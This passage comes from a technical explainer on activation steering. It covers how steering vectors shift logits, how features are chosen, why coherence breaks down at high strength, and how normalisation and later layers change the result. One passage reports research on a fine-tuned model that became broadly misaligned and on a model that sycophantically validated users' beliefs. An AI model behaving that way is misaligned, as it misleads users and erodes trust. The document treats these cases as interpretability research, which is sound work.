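In steering, a vector's component in the bottom band can change which of the leading candidates the model picks, even though it contributes little to the vector's list of top tokens. The previous section's estimate of spread would miss this effect, since it also counted every token equally. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because Xu replaced parts of naturally occurring states rather than adding steering vectors.

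### Dark directions and reliance on the prompt

Xu studied only the final state. In the middle layers, dark directions appear to help models use the text in their context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) experimented on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without changing the first token's state, so the attention sink at that token cannot have caused their results.

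In one test, the models read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again, a repetition that models normally continue almost perfectly. The team swapped the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers. For most choices of early or middle layers, this reduced Qwen's copying accuracy nearly to zero. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the singular-value ranking, using enough directions to do the same damage on ordinary text. Copying accuracy then stayed largely intact. Llama's copying accuracy fell less than Qwen's when the dark components were swapped, but still more than under the control.

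The next test used passages from NQ-Swap and ConflictQA that contradict well-known facts. A model that relies on the passage should give the passage's answer a higher probability than the alternative. The team also tested plain factual questions from Cities, which have no passage, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The table shows how often the expected answer had the higher probability, before and after the team shuffled components between positions in layers 20 to 23.

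| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, the damage was almost entirely limited to questions that depend on the passage. Llama showed the same pattern, but the effect on ConflictQA was only four points. Strengthening the dark part of the state made both models rely more on the passage, though in Llama the gain peaked at a modest strength and shrank at higher ones.

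Kuleshova and colleagues used this to detect answers that the source text doesn't support. Their detector mainly measures the share of the state's length that lies in the dark space, where a small share suggests that the model is not using the source. A second score estimates how much the model draws on stored knowledge. On question answering, the detector ranked an unsupported answer above a supported one 71% to 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. Replacing the dark space with a random or middle subspace brought the dark-space score close to chance in most cases.

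These findings are compatible with Cancedda's swap experiment. In both studies, swapping dark components did little harm to predictions on ordinary text. The damage that Kuleshova and colleagues found was on tasks that require copying from the context. It is still unclear how the dark directions help, but the team guesses that they guide attention in later layers. If so, a steering vector with a dark component at layer 20 could change how a model uses its prompt, and the vector's list of top tokens would not show this.

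Directions outside the bottom 5% can also align weakly with the unembedding. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) separates the directions closest to the predicted token's unembedding row from the rest of the state in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the closest directions had fewer than twenty effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width. The remaining thousands of dimensions were only weakly aligned with the output, but generation still depended on them at every step. This division depends on the prompts and the predicted token, so it may not match the division by singular values.

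### The shape of the changes in Wv

Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis summarise how the V numbers in Wv are distributed. Write x_t for the entry of token t and m for the average entry. The standard deviation s is the root mean square of x_t − m. It measures the amount again, since it equals the length of the centred Wv divided by √V. The other two describe the shape, and multiplying v by a positive number leaves them unchanged:

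skewness = average of ((x_t − m)/s)³

kurtosis = average of ((x_t − m)/s)⁴

Skewness is positive when the largest changes are mostly gains and negative when they are mostly losses. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens stand far above or below the rest. The table gives both for some idealised patterns over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Pattern of logit changes | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
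| Bell curve | 0 | 3 |
| 50 tokens rise equally, the rest stay put | 32 | about 1,000 |
| 50 tokens fall equally, the rest stay put | −32 | about 1,000 |
| Half the tokens rise, half fall equally | 0 | 1 |

A residual-stream edit can't produce patterns as sharp as those in the second and third rows for an arbitrary set of tokens. With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, raising only one token's logit would give a kurtosis of about 128,000. The closest approximation a steering vector can produce has a kurtosis of about 134, if the changes in the other tokens' logits follow a bell curve.

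Researchers have mostly used these statistics to classify the directions that sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states as sums of a few directions, called features or latents, which it picks from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. In 2024 researchers computed Wv for features from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Most of the distributions looked roughly like a bell curve with a tail of related tokens, but some features stood out:

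- **Prediction features** have positive skewness. They raise a recognisable class of tokens, such as numbers, words in capitals or verbs ending in "-ing".
- **Suppression features** have negative skewness, because they push down one group of tokens more than they raise any other.
- **Partition features** have a large standard deviation and low kurtosis. They raise roughly half the vocabulary and lower the other half, depending on whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter.

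A prediction feature is the best candidate for steering towards particular words. A partition feature would mostly change spacing and capitalisation across tens of thousands of tokens. A feature's top tokens don't always show which kind it is. One feature's top tokens were all pairs of capital letters, but the full distribution showed that it raised the logits of many kinds of capitalised tokens. The 2024 analysis didn't measure how common each class is, and it mainly covered one layer of a small model.

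In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) extended this approach to every layer of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it raised most had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few of its top hundred tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the Gemma features and a fifth of the Llama features passed. In Llama the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. The cut-offs were medians from one chosen layer, so the exact shares are somewhat arbitrary. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the Gemma averages ranged from 10% to 50%, but the trend across layers barely changed.

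Liu and Deng also tested the lists by removing one feature at a time from the model's state and measuring the logit of the token at the top of that feature's list. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same position changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The list of top tokens is therefore a fair guide to the direct effect of the semantic features, which are a minority. Many other features, especially in the middle layers, affect which tokens the next layer attends to.

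### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature that detects a word need not make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that choosing steering features by the texts that activate them, as is usual, therefore often picks the wrong ones. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates on "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model produce "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

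Their alternative begins with the twenty tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature. They give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature strongly, and find the token from the list that now ranks highest. The output score is essentially that token's probability, slightly discounted for its rank, minus the same quantity without amplification. Computing it takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. An input score measures how often the tokens that activate the feature appear in the same list. In the first half of the Gemma 2 models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed.

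Dropping features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of all features and raised the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation from roughly 0.55 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing features at random didn't help. The filter also improved results among late-layer features alone, so its benefit doesn't come only from favouring later layers.

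The output score looks less impressive on AxBench, a benchmark that combines grades for whether the text contains the concept, is fluent, and follows the instructions. The table gives scores for two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
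| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench first reported. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each feature with a concept, so filtering out weak features drops their concepts too, while the other methods' scores cover the full set. The filtered features still beat a difference of means by a wide margin, but simple prompting scored far higher than both.

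The output score has a built-in preference for features that act through a clear list of words. A trait that shows in how an answer is argued, with no characteristic vocabulary, would score low even if the feature controlled it well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method from OpenAI that avoids this limitation by starting from the behaviour. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer:

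attribution of feature f = −(g · f) × ((h − h̄) · f)

Here h is the model's state at a middle layer, h̄ is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The first factor measures how much a small push along f would make the answer more likely, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature scores high only if it could promote the answer and was active. Because the gradient passes through all the later layers, the estimate includes indirect effects that a token list misses.

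Their test cases were a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health advice that had become misaligned more broadly, and a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case they picked the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. For comparison they picked the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, a ranking that has the same weakness as a difference of means. They then steered with every feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. In both cases more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

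But a feature can strongly affect a behaviour without being specific to it. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. Its top tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so using it to make a model more validating would change much else too. Selecting features by their effect on one behaviour shows little about their other effects unless the grader also checks for unwanted changes.

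Another difficulty is that autoencoders often split one concept across several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested methods that rank features by statistics of their activations and steer with the top 100 or more together. Some sets that replaced half of the top 100 with random lower-ranked features worked better than the top 100. They therefore added each top feature's closest neighbours in direction, weighted by similarity. This improved success rates in all the comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points and at most by 4.5, and fluency stayed about the same.

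None of these selection experiments measured how much steering moved the logits of unrelated tokens, so the evidence that selection narrows the spread is indirect. AxBench's grades for fluency and following instructions would fall if steering disturbed too many other words, and the filtered features still scored better overall. But even a well-chosen feature is only one direction, so its effects on different tokens can't be adjusted separately. For example, the five tokens that a hair feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 raises most are all forms of "hair", including "Hair" and "hairs", and no choice of α would raise one without the others.

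Selecting a feature doesn't determine how strongly to steer with it, either. At a well-chosen strength, the same feature led the model to write about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". At a higher strength, the model repeated the word "hair" over and over.

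## What happens as the steering gets stronger

The formula αWv implies that doubling the strength α doubles every change in the logits. In practice, the text often becomes incoherent as α increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and graded each answer for coherence. All 313 answers passed at a strength of 1, 63 passed at 3, and 4 passed at 5.

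When strong steering degrades the output, the cause may be the final normalisation or the softmax rather than the unembedding. Both respond differently to strong steering than to weak, and either can cause this even when the direction is good.

### Two meanings of noise

People who say that strong steering "adds noise" may mean either of two things, both measurable. One is drift, in which probability moves to tokens unrelated to the aim. If U is the set of unrelated tokens, P₀ the unsteered prediction and P_α the steered one, then

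drift(α) = Σ over t in U of max(0, P_α(t) − P₀(t))

The other is loss of the prompt, in which the model's predictions stop depending on what it has read. To measure it, one runs the steered model on many prompts c, averages the predictions into a single distribution P̄_α, and computes how far each prediction lies from that average:

dependence(α) = average over c of KL(P_α(· | c) ‖ P̄_α)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same. A model that repeats "hair" regardless of the prompt has almost no drift or dependence, while one that occasionally inserts a random word into a sensible answer has some drift and nearly full dependence.

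Most experiments record stand-ins instead, such as a coherence grade from another model, a benchmark score, or perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), as is usual, the effect on toxicity, fear or sadness levelled off as α grew, while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse beyond a certain strength. The stand-ins don't always match. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence in ways that neither perplexity nor benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following predicted.

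### Strength relative to the state

The number α means little by itself, because its effect depends on the length of v and on the length of the state that v joins. A more useful measure is the ratio of the two lengths:

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own state for ‖h‖, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the typical length at the layer. Values of r near 1 are common. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the state to work well. But the state usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector with r = 1 in the middle of the network may be a smaller fraction of the last state's length, unless later layers amplify it.

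Equal values of r can give different results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled the push in proportion to the length of the state, which was about 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 75 at layer 22. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the researchers blame this for a collapse in coherence there. The results also depend on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used factors up to 3 when steering every token, but up to 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model when steering only the last token of the prompt.

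### Normalisation shrinks the original logits

The formula αWv holds the final normalisation's divisor fixed. Without that assumption, the divisor grows as the state gets longer. If v is perpendicular to h, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length as ‖h‖√(1 + r²), and the steered logits become

z_steered = (z + αWv) / √(1 + r²)

(For LayerNorm, h and v are the vectors after subtracting their means, and the learned offset is added after the division.) The division also shrinks the original logits z. Suppose the top token's logit in z is 10 higher than a rival's.

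| Relative strength r | Original logits multiplied by | Lead of 10 becomes | Odds over the rival, before v's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 8.94 | 7,700 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 7.07 | 1,180 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 4.47 | 88 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 1.96 | 7 to 1 |

A token with odds of 1,180 to 1 against another token can still have a low probability, because its probability depends on the combined weight of the whole vocabulary. If one token's logit is 15 higher than each of 100,000 others, it has a probability of 97%. Multiplying all these leads by 0.707 reduces that to 29%.

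If v isn't perpendicular to h, part of it adds to h or cancels some of it. At r = 1, the original logits keep 81% of their size when the cosine between v and h is 0.3, and 59% when it is −0.3.

As with the entropy neurons, this damping flattens the probabilities without reordering the tokens, so with RMSNorm and greedy decoding it can't change the output by itself. When the model samples, the damping acts like a higher temperature. r = 1 corresponds to a temperature of 1.41 and r = 2 to 2.24. The αWv term still adds its own differences between the logits, so the output flattens only if that term doesn't raise one token clearly above the rest.

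Normalisation inside the network can also weaken the steering vector's effect. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than those for neighbouring layers. They trained new vectors at each step between layers 24 and 25, and found that one inserted just after layer 25's input LayerNorm recovered most of the lost performance. At least for that vector, the loss therefore occurred at the LayerNorm rather than in the unembedding.

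### The softmax rewards spread

Even with the divisor fixed, small unwanted changes to the logits can greatly lower the target's probability, because the softmax exponentiates the logits and gains and losses of equal size don't cancel. For example, if two tokens start out equally likely and one's logit rises by 2 while the other's falls by 2, their exponentials are multiplied by 7.4 and 0.14, and their combined weight becomes 3.8 times as large.

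The same happens across the vocabulary. Suppose that each unit of α raises the target's logit by m and changes the unlikely tokens' logits by random amounts that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average of exp(αx) over such a bell curve is exp(α²s²/2). The target's log-odds against all the unlikely tokens taken together therefore change by

αm − α²s²/2

The gain grows in proportion to α, but the penalty grows with its square. The log-odds peak at α = m/s² and are back where they started at α = 2m/s². With m = 1 and s = 0.5:

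| α | Target's logit gain | Penalty from spread | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The steering multiplies the target's odds by at most 7.4, and at α = 8 the unlikely tokens have gained as much as the target.

This is an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions. The changes must follow a bell curve and be unrelated to how likely each token was before. No small group of tokens may dominate the total. The average exp(α²s²/2) also comes mostly from tokens whose changes lie about αs standard deviations above the mean, so the vocabulary must be large enough to contain some. For V tokens that requires roughly

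αs < √(2 ln V)

which is 4.85 for a vocabulary of 128,000. With s = 0.5 the formula therefore holds up to α ≈ 9.7. Past that point a few of the most favoured tokens take over the sum. Physicists know this change as the freezing transition of the random energy model, which *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) describes in its simplest form. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) points out that a softmax over random bell-curve logits is the same model.

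The limit also determines whether the target declines at all. The peak at α = m/s² falls inside the valid range only if m/s, the target's gain over the rest in standard deviations, is below about 4.85. A larger gain exceeds nearly any that chance would produce among 128,000 tokens, so the target stays ahead however strong the steering. By the earlier estimate 1/(c√d), with d = 4,096, the decline requires a cosine c below about 0.08 between v and the target's row. The example's s = 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.03, which means the vector is very poorly aimed. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector for the Llama model had a best cosine of 0.12, so by this calculation it would never reach the decline. Real changes don't follow a bell curve so closely, though, and a few unrelated tokens with unusually large gains could cause a decline.

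In ordinary predictions a small group of tokens does dominate, contrary to the assumption. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits of models from four families and found that a token's logit falls steadily with the logarithm of its rank, with a slope of 1.4 to 1.7. At a slope of 1.5 and without steering, the ten most likely tokens hold about three quarters of the probability, and the roughly 127,000 tokens below rank 1,000 hold 2%. If steering changes the logits of these low-ranked tokens by amounts that follow a bell curve, and the top tokens' logits stay the same, the low-ranked tokens' share rises to about 14% at αs = 2 and about two thirds at αs = 3. On this account, the text can look fine over a wide range of strengths and then break down quickly. Narashiman and colleagues did not study how steering changes logits, so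 the bell curve remains an assumption.

Normalisation also limits the spread from v, because it replaces α with an effective strength of α/√(1 + r²), which never exceeds ‖h‖/‖v‖. If v is a fifth as long as h, the effective strength stays below 5 however large α gets. The original prediction's lead over the other tokens keeps shrinking even as the spread from v levels off.

### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

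The fullest theory of steering strength avoids the bell-curve assumption. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau analyse a simplified model that has no final normalisation and no later layers. Its vocabulary divides into separate concepts, each context contains tokens from one concept only, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. They assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly and steer it with a difference of means. The result is

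P_α(t) ∝ P₀(t) · exp(α M(t))

M(t) is the average log-probability of token t over the contexts with the concept, minus the average over the contexts without it. M(t) is positive for the target concept's tokens and negative for all others.

The derivative of log P_α(t) with respect to α is M(t) minus the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises as long as its M is above that average. Steering keeps moving probability to tokens with high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. So most tokens rise to a single peak and then decline. A token with a lower M peaks at a smaller α, so the tokens of the other concepts all peak before those of the target.

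In a made-up example with three tokens, "table" has M = −1, "happy" has M = 1 and "joyful" has M = 2.

| α | table | happy | joyful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 52% near α = 1.7, then nearly all of it shifts to "joyful". The theory predicts that the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Drift is zero throughout, so the drop in "happy" does not mean that strong steering has turned into noise. The model's output does become less varied and less influenced by the prompt.

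The same paper works out the cost to the model's predictions in general. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P for the token that actually comes next in a text, so higher is worse. Near α = 0 it grows as

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

This is the earlier formula for the change in the prediction, averaged over contexts, so likely tokens again count most. If the standard deviation of M is 0.5 in a typical context, the cross-entropy rises by about 0.125 at α = 1, which multiplies perplexity by 1.13, and by about 0.5 at α = 2, which multiplies it by 1.65.

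The change in loss has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. Their conclusion holds when the model has learned its training data perfectly and the text resembles that data. It doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, such as those Sinii and colleagues obtained in mathematics.

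### The limit of a very strong push

A proposition in the same paper covers real transformers, with their normalisation and later layers. If one adds αv at every position in layer ℓ and lets α grow without bound, the logits approach

W · Norm(v)

and for negative α they approach W · Norm(−v). The vector αv travels up the residual stream through the additive connections and grows without limit. The later layers normalise their inputs, so what they add stays bounded, and the final normalisation makes those additions negligible next to αv. Nothing in the limit depends on the prompt, and dependence in the sense defined above falls to zero.

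The limit is also the logit lens reading of v, with the final normalisation included. For a vector from a middle layer, the lens is usually only a rough guide to the effect of steering, but it is exact for an extremely strong push. Whether such a push produces drift therefore depends on which tokens rank highest under the lens.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models: a one-layer model they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, another model wrote 500 responses that expressed it. They compared these with either 500 responses that the steered model generated from an empty prompt or 500 that expressed the opposite concept.

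The rise and fall appeared across models and concepts, and a few tokens dominated at large α. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened out at large |α|, as expected once predictions no longer depend on the input. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell as steering towards "evil" grew stronger.

The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed the predicted S-curve, with less regular results for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. The grader counted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the curve measures whether the concept appears, not whether the text is usable. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" had a false early peak because the grader accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter grading prompt removed most of this peak. Those early words are also a form of spread,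 since the steering reached tokens similar to the target before the target itself.

### Evidence against "only noise"

In these tests, most of the highest-probability tokens at a very large α were related to the concept. They would have been arbitrary if strong steering only added noise. At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included the following words.

| Concept | Some of the most probable tokens at α = 200 |
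|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Mathematics | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Medicine | cardiovascular, neurological, clinical, patients |
| Evil | destruction, terror, murderous, deadly |
| Apathy | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |

These are selected words, so they show that related tokens reach the top but not how much probability they hold. They also come mostly from steering in the middle and late layers. In early layers, the dominant tokens were less related to the concept. For some layers and concepts, the most probable token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation. At α = −200, none of the top tokens in the plotted cases were related to the concept, which is unsurprising because steering away from joy doesn't steer toward any particular concept.

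Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found the same kind of takeover with a much smaller edit. They changed single numbers in the output of one attention head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each number multiplies one column of a weight matrix, so raising it pushes the model along one fixed direction. As they raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, the model's prediction moved steadily closer to its prediction at 100,000. Raising two different numbers led to different predictions, which moved further apart as the multiplier grew.

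Each unit's effect on the answers depended on which tokens it promoted. On a yes-or-no question whose answer was "yes", unit 84 promoted "yes" and suppressed "no", whereas units 44 and 100 promoted irrelevant or wrong tokens. Steering unit 84 alone raised accuracy on the question set from 70.5% to 74.5%, slightly above the 73.7% from a leading method that steers the full head. Unit 84 was the best of the 32 units tested in that head, so some of its advantage may be luck, though luck less easily explains the contrast between units. Combining four helpful units worked even better, and adding two harmful ones undid part of the gain.

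So strong steering replaces the model's prediction with a fixed one, and the direction determines whether that prediction is relevant. Even a relevant prediction is of little use if it is the same for every prompt. A better direction wouldn't fix this problem, which comes from adding one vector so strongly in every context.

### Normalisation or unfamiliar states

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a competing account of why strong steering fails. It argues that a large push moves the state away from the activation manifold, the region that the model's states occupied during training, and that later layers can't process such a state reliably.

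Their measurements separate how strongly the model favors the concept from the quality of its text. For each question they took two matched answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility is the log-odds of the two answers together against every other text the model might write, so it falls when probability shifts to other text. In a Gemma 2 and a Qwen 2.5 model, preference rose linearly while the steering was weak, then curved and finally flattened out. Utility was highest near zero strength, declined in both directions and then settled at a low level. Small changes to the model's weights produced similarly shaped curves.

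Xu and colleagues fitted the curves with a straight line multiplied by a decay factor:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

The fits usually explained more than 95% of the variation, but a good fit can't show that unfamiliar states cause the decline, because ordinary normalisation produces a curve from the same family. When α₀ = 0, p = ½ and L = (‖h‖/‖v‖)², D(α) becomes 1/√(1 + r²), which is exactly the damping from the final normalisation. Comparing the fitted p and L with these values would be a better test.

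*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* provides better evidence for the manifold account. The researchers trained a generative model on a language model's internal states and used it to move steered states back towards typical ones. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with autoencoder features, this correction improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent. Rescaling a state does not change the input to a layer that normalises it first, so a correction that helps is probably changing the state's direction too. The next section covers how later layers react to unusual directions, which is a separate question from the unembedding.

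### Keeping the length fixed

If a longer state causes trouble, an obvious reply is to turn the state towards v without lengthening it. Spherical steering does this. Let v̂ be the steering direction scaled to length 1, and u the part of h perpendicular to it, also scaled to length 1. The method replaces h with

‖h‖ · (γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) u)

where γ, between −1 and 1, is the cosine that the steered state should have with v̂. This gives strength a fixed scale, and every token ends at the same angle however long its state was.

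Rotating h toward v without changing its length still damps the original logits. If h starts out perpendicular to v, the rotation multiplies them by √(1 − γ²), the same factor as the 1/√(1 + r²) from an ordinary push that reaches the same angle. At γ = 0.7, which corresponds to r = 0.98, both factors are 0.71. The two edits give the same logits when applied just before the final normalisation and unembedding, because the normalisation removes any difference in length. Their effects can differ only when they are applied at earlier layers, where the length of the state affects how much the later layers' additions change its direction.

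Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much a state's length matters. They compared six methods for steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, always steering three quarters of the way up the network. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the model's states. Classifiers given only a state's direction did about as well as those given the whole state, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance. So the concepts are represented mostly by direction, as the spherical methods assume.

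Keeping the length fixed didn't make the output more stable. An ordinary push behaved much the same whether or not the researchers scaled the result back to its original length. They also chose α separately for each token, so that the push reached the same angle as spherical steering but let the state grow. Compared with spherical steering, this gave much lower perplexity on unrelated text at large angles, and the MMLU score fell less. Spherical steering had the strongest effect on the target tasks at moderate angles, though.

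They then took spherical steering at γ = 0.7 and multiplied the state's length by different factors. Making the state 1.2 times as long as the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving its length unchanged, and task scores moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The factor of 1.2 was the largest they tried, so the best value may be higher. An ordinary push to the same angle makes a state perpendicular to the steering direction 1.4 times as long. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for the rest of the context. It may also give less weight to whatever the later layers add in response to an unusual input. Their experiments used one layer per model and one random seed, and don't settle which explanation is right.

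Angular steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) makes a smaller change. It rotates the part of the state that lies in a fixed plane and leaves the rest alone. The plane is spanned by the steering direction and a second direction that captures how the steering direction varies between layers. The push can't be stronger than the part of the state already in the plane, which limits both the damage and the effect. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the normalised input of every attention and feedforward block rather than to the stream itself, so it doesn't reach the unembedding directly and affects the logits only through the layers' response.

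Vu and Nguyen rotated the states within a plane through a full circle, in steps of 10 degrees. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle. Two 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent over a wide range of angles, and sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to several features sharing the same plane, which is more likely in a small model.

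A variant that turned only the states already pointing towards the steering direction had lower and steadier perplexity. Models steered this way scored close to the unsteered models on six benchmarks, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

The improvement from the selective variant fits the findings on fixed strengths. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a single target angle for all tokens forces large rotations on states almost unrelated to the concept, so it reduces the target angle for those states. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the α at which a token peaks also varies with context. They suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the value below it that brings out the concept most for an acceptable rise in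 cross-entropy. This gives a sensible average setting, but a single α will still be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

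## What later layers do with a vector added earlier

Developers usually add a steering vector in the middle of the network. The many layers after that point take the shifted state as input and change their outputs, so αWv may not accurately predict which tokens' logits rise.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose v enters at layer ℓ with strength α. Let Δc_k be the resulting change in what a later component k, such as an attention head or a feedforward network, adds to the stream. The last state becomes

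h_steered = h + αv + Σ_k Δc_k

and, with the final normalisation's divisor held fixed, the logits change by

Δz = αWv + W Σ_k Δc_k

The term αWv is the direct effect and the rest is the indirect effect. Only the positions that receive v have a direct effect. Adding v to just the words of a question can change the later answer only through attention, which carries information between positions.

To measure the indirect effect, one can add αv at layer ℓ, let the later layers run, and subtract αv just before the final normalisation. Adding αv only at that last point gives the direct effect. Projecting v out of the final state instead of subtracting αv is less precise, because it also removes whatever the model would have written along v without steering. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because the final normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on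 the whole state.

Patching attributes the indirect effect to individual components. Researchers run the model with and without steering, then repeat the steered run with a single component's output reset to its unsteered value. The drop in the steering effect is that component's contribution.

Gradients are a cheaper approximation. Let J(x) be the d-by-d matrix of derivatives of the last state with respect to the state at layer ℓ, for a prompt x. For a small push,

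Δz ≈ αW J(x) v, or for one token, Δz_t ≈ α (J(x)ᵀu_t) · v

The residual stream carries v unchanged through the later layers, which contributes an identity matrix to J(x). Replacing J(x) with the identity gives αWv again, so the indirect effect comes from the difference between J(x) and the identity. Unlike W, J(x) depends on the prompt.

Adding the same vector v to the residual stream h can raise different tokens in different prompts because of its effect on later layers. Suppose a feedforward unit in a later layer computes k · h and, when the result is above 4, raises the logit of "train" by k · h − 4. Otherwise it adds nothing. Adding v raises k · h by 3. In a prompt where k · h was 3, it becomes 6, and the unit raises "train" by 2. In a prompt where k · h was −1, it becomes 2, and the unit still adds nothing. The direct effect of v on the logits is the same in both prompts, so the difference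 comes from the unit.

The main reason to steer inside the model is that later layers can turn a vector added earlier into different token changes in different contexts. A fixed vector added at the last layer raises and lowers the same tokens' logits in every context, much as a fixed set of logit bonuses would.

### Routes through attention and feedforward networks

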